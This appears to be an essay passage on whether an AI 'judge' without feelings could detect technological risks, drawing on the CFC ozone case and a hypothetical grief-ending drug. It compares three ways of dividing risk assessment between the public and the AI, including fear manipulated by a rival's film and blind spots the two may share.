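A judge who relies on people's fears can't learn about the risks of a technology that nobody fears. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were such a technology for decades. Refrigerators had used poisonous gases until Thomas Midgley helped to find a safe replacement, which he demonstrated in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle. As late as 1973, James Lovelock and his colleagues, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would destroy the ozone layer.

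Molina and Rowland found the danger by asking what eventually happens to a gas that hardly reacts with anything, and they became alarmed after they had calculated the answer. A judge without dread could have asked the same question if it routinely worked out what becomes of every new substance. It would also have known that the result mattered, because people had already said a great deal about cancer and failed harvests.

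A harder case is a technology that threatens something nobody has thought of as vulnerable. Imagine a cheap, safe drug that ends grief within a day. Nobody has said they are afraid of it, and a judge that counted suffering would approve. Someone who imagined taking it after their child's death might recoil and realise that they did not want to stop missing the child so soon. A judge could find something similar in what bereaved people have written, but only if it suspected that grief was worth keeping. It could also describe the drug to people and ask what they would be afraid of losing. This would work even if the judge felt nothing, but it would still depend on people who can feel that fear.

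### Three ways to divide the work

People could tell the judge what they fear and let it weigh those fears. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a similar method for allocating donated kidneys. It would build human moral judgements into an AI system while avoiding ignorance, confusion and bias. For the rare-disaster plant, residents would say what they dread losing, and the judge would check the facts and compare these losses with the five deaths a year at the other plant.

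This arrangement depends heavily on the fears being honest. If a rival company paid for a frightening film that alarmed 90% of towns, whether or not their plant had a fault, the alarm would no longer help the judge find the faulty plants. The judge could ask people when and why they became afraid, but it might not detect a skilful campaign. If nobody was afraid, the judge would have no fears to consider and might approve the technology by default, as it would probably have approved CFCs in 1930.

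The judge could instead estimate the probabilities and consequences and leave the decision to people. This is close to what Giubilini and Savulescu want, and Danielsen and Roeser could accept it too. Manipulating the public would not change the estimates, but it could change the decision, because frightened voters might ignore a reassuring figure. If people felt no fear, they might ignore an alarming one, as the executives did when they postponed new defences at Fukushima. The estimates would also cover only the harms somebody had asked about. Even a perfect forecast of the grief drug's effects on health and employment might leave out what people would lose by taking it.

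A third possibility is for people and the judge to reach separate conclusions and then examine where they disagree. If each independently overlooks 20% of serious dangers, both will miss only 4%. But there would be more false alarms. If each independently objects to 10% of safe technologies, at least one will object to 19%. If they still disagree after examining their reasons, somebody has to make the decision, and in an emergency there may be no time for that examination.

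Manipulated fear does less damage here, because it would create a gap between the public's view and the judge's, which investigators could trace to the film. But the gap is informative only if the two views are independent. People who see the judge's estimate first may adjust their own to match it, so both sides should record their conclusions before comparing them. A judge that learned about danger from human writing may also share its writers' blind spots. If it overlooked exactly the same dangers as people do, both would still miss 20%. When nobody fears a technology, the public and the judge may agree, for the same bad reason, that it is safe, leaving investigators no gap to examine.
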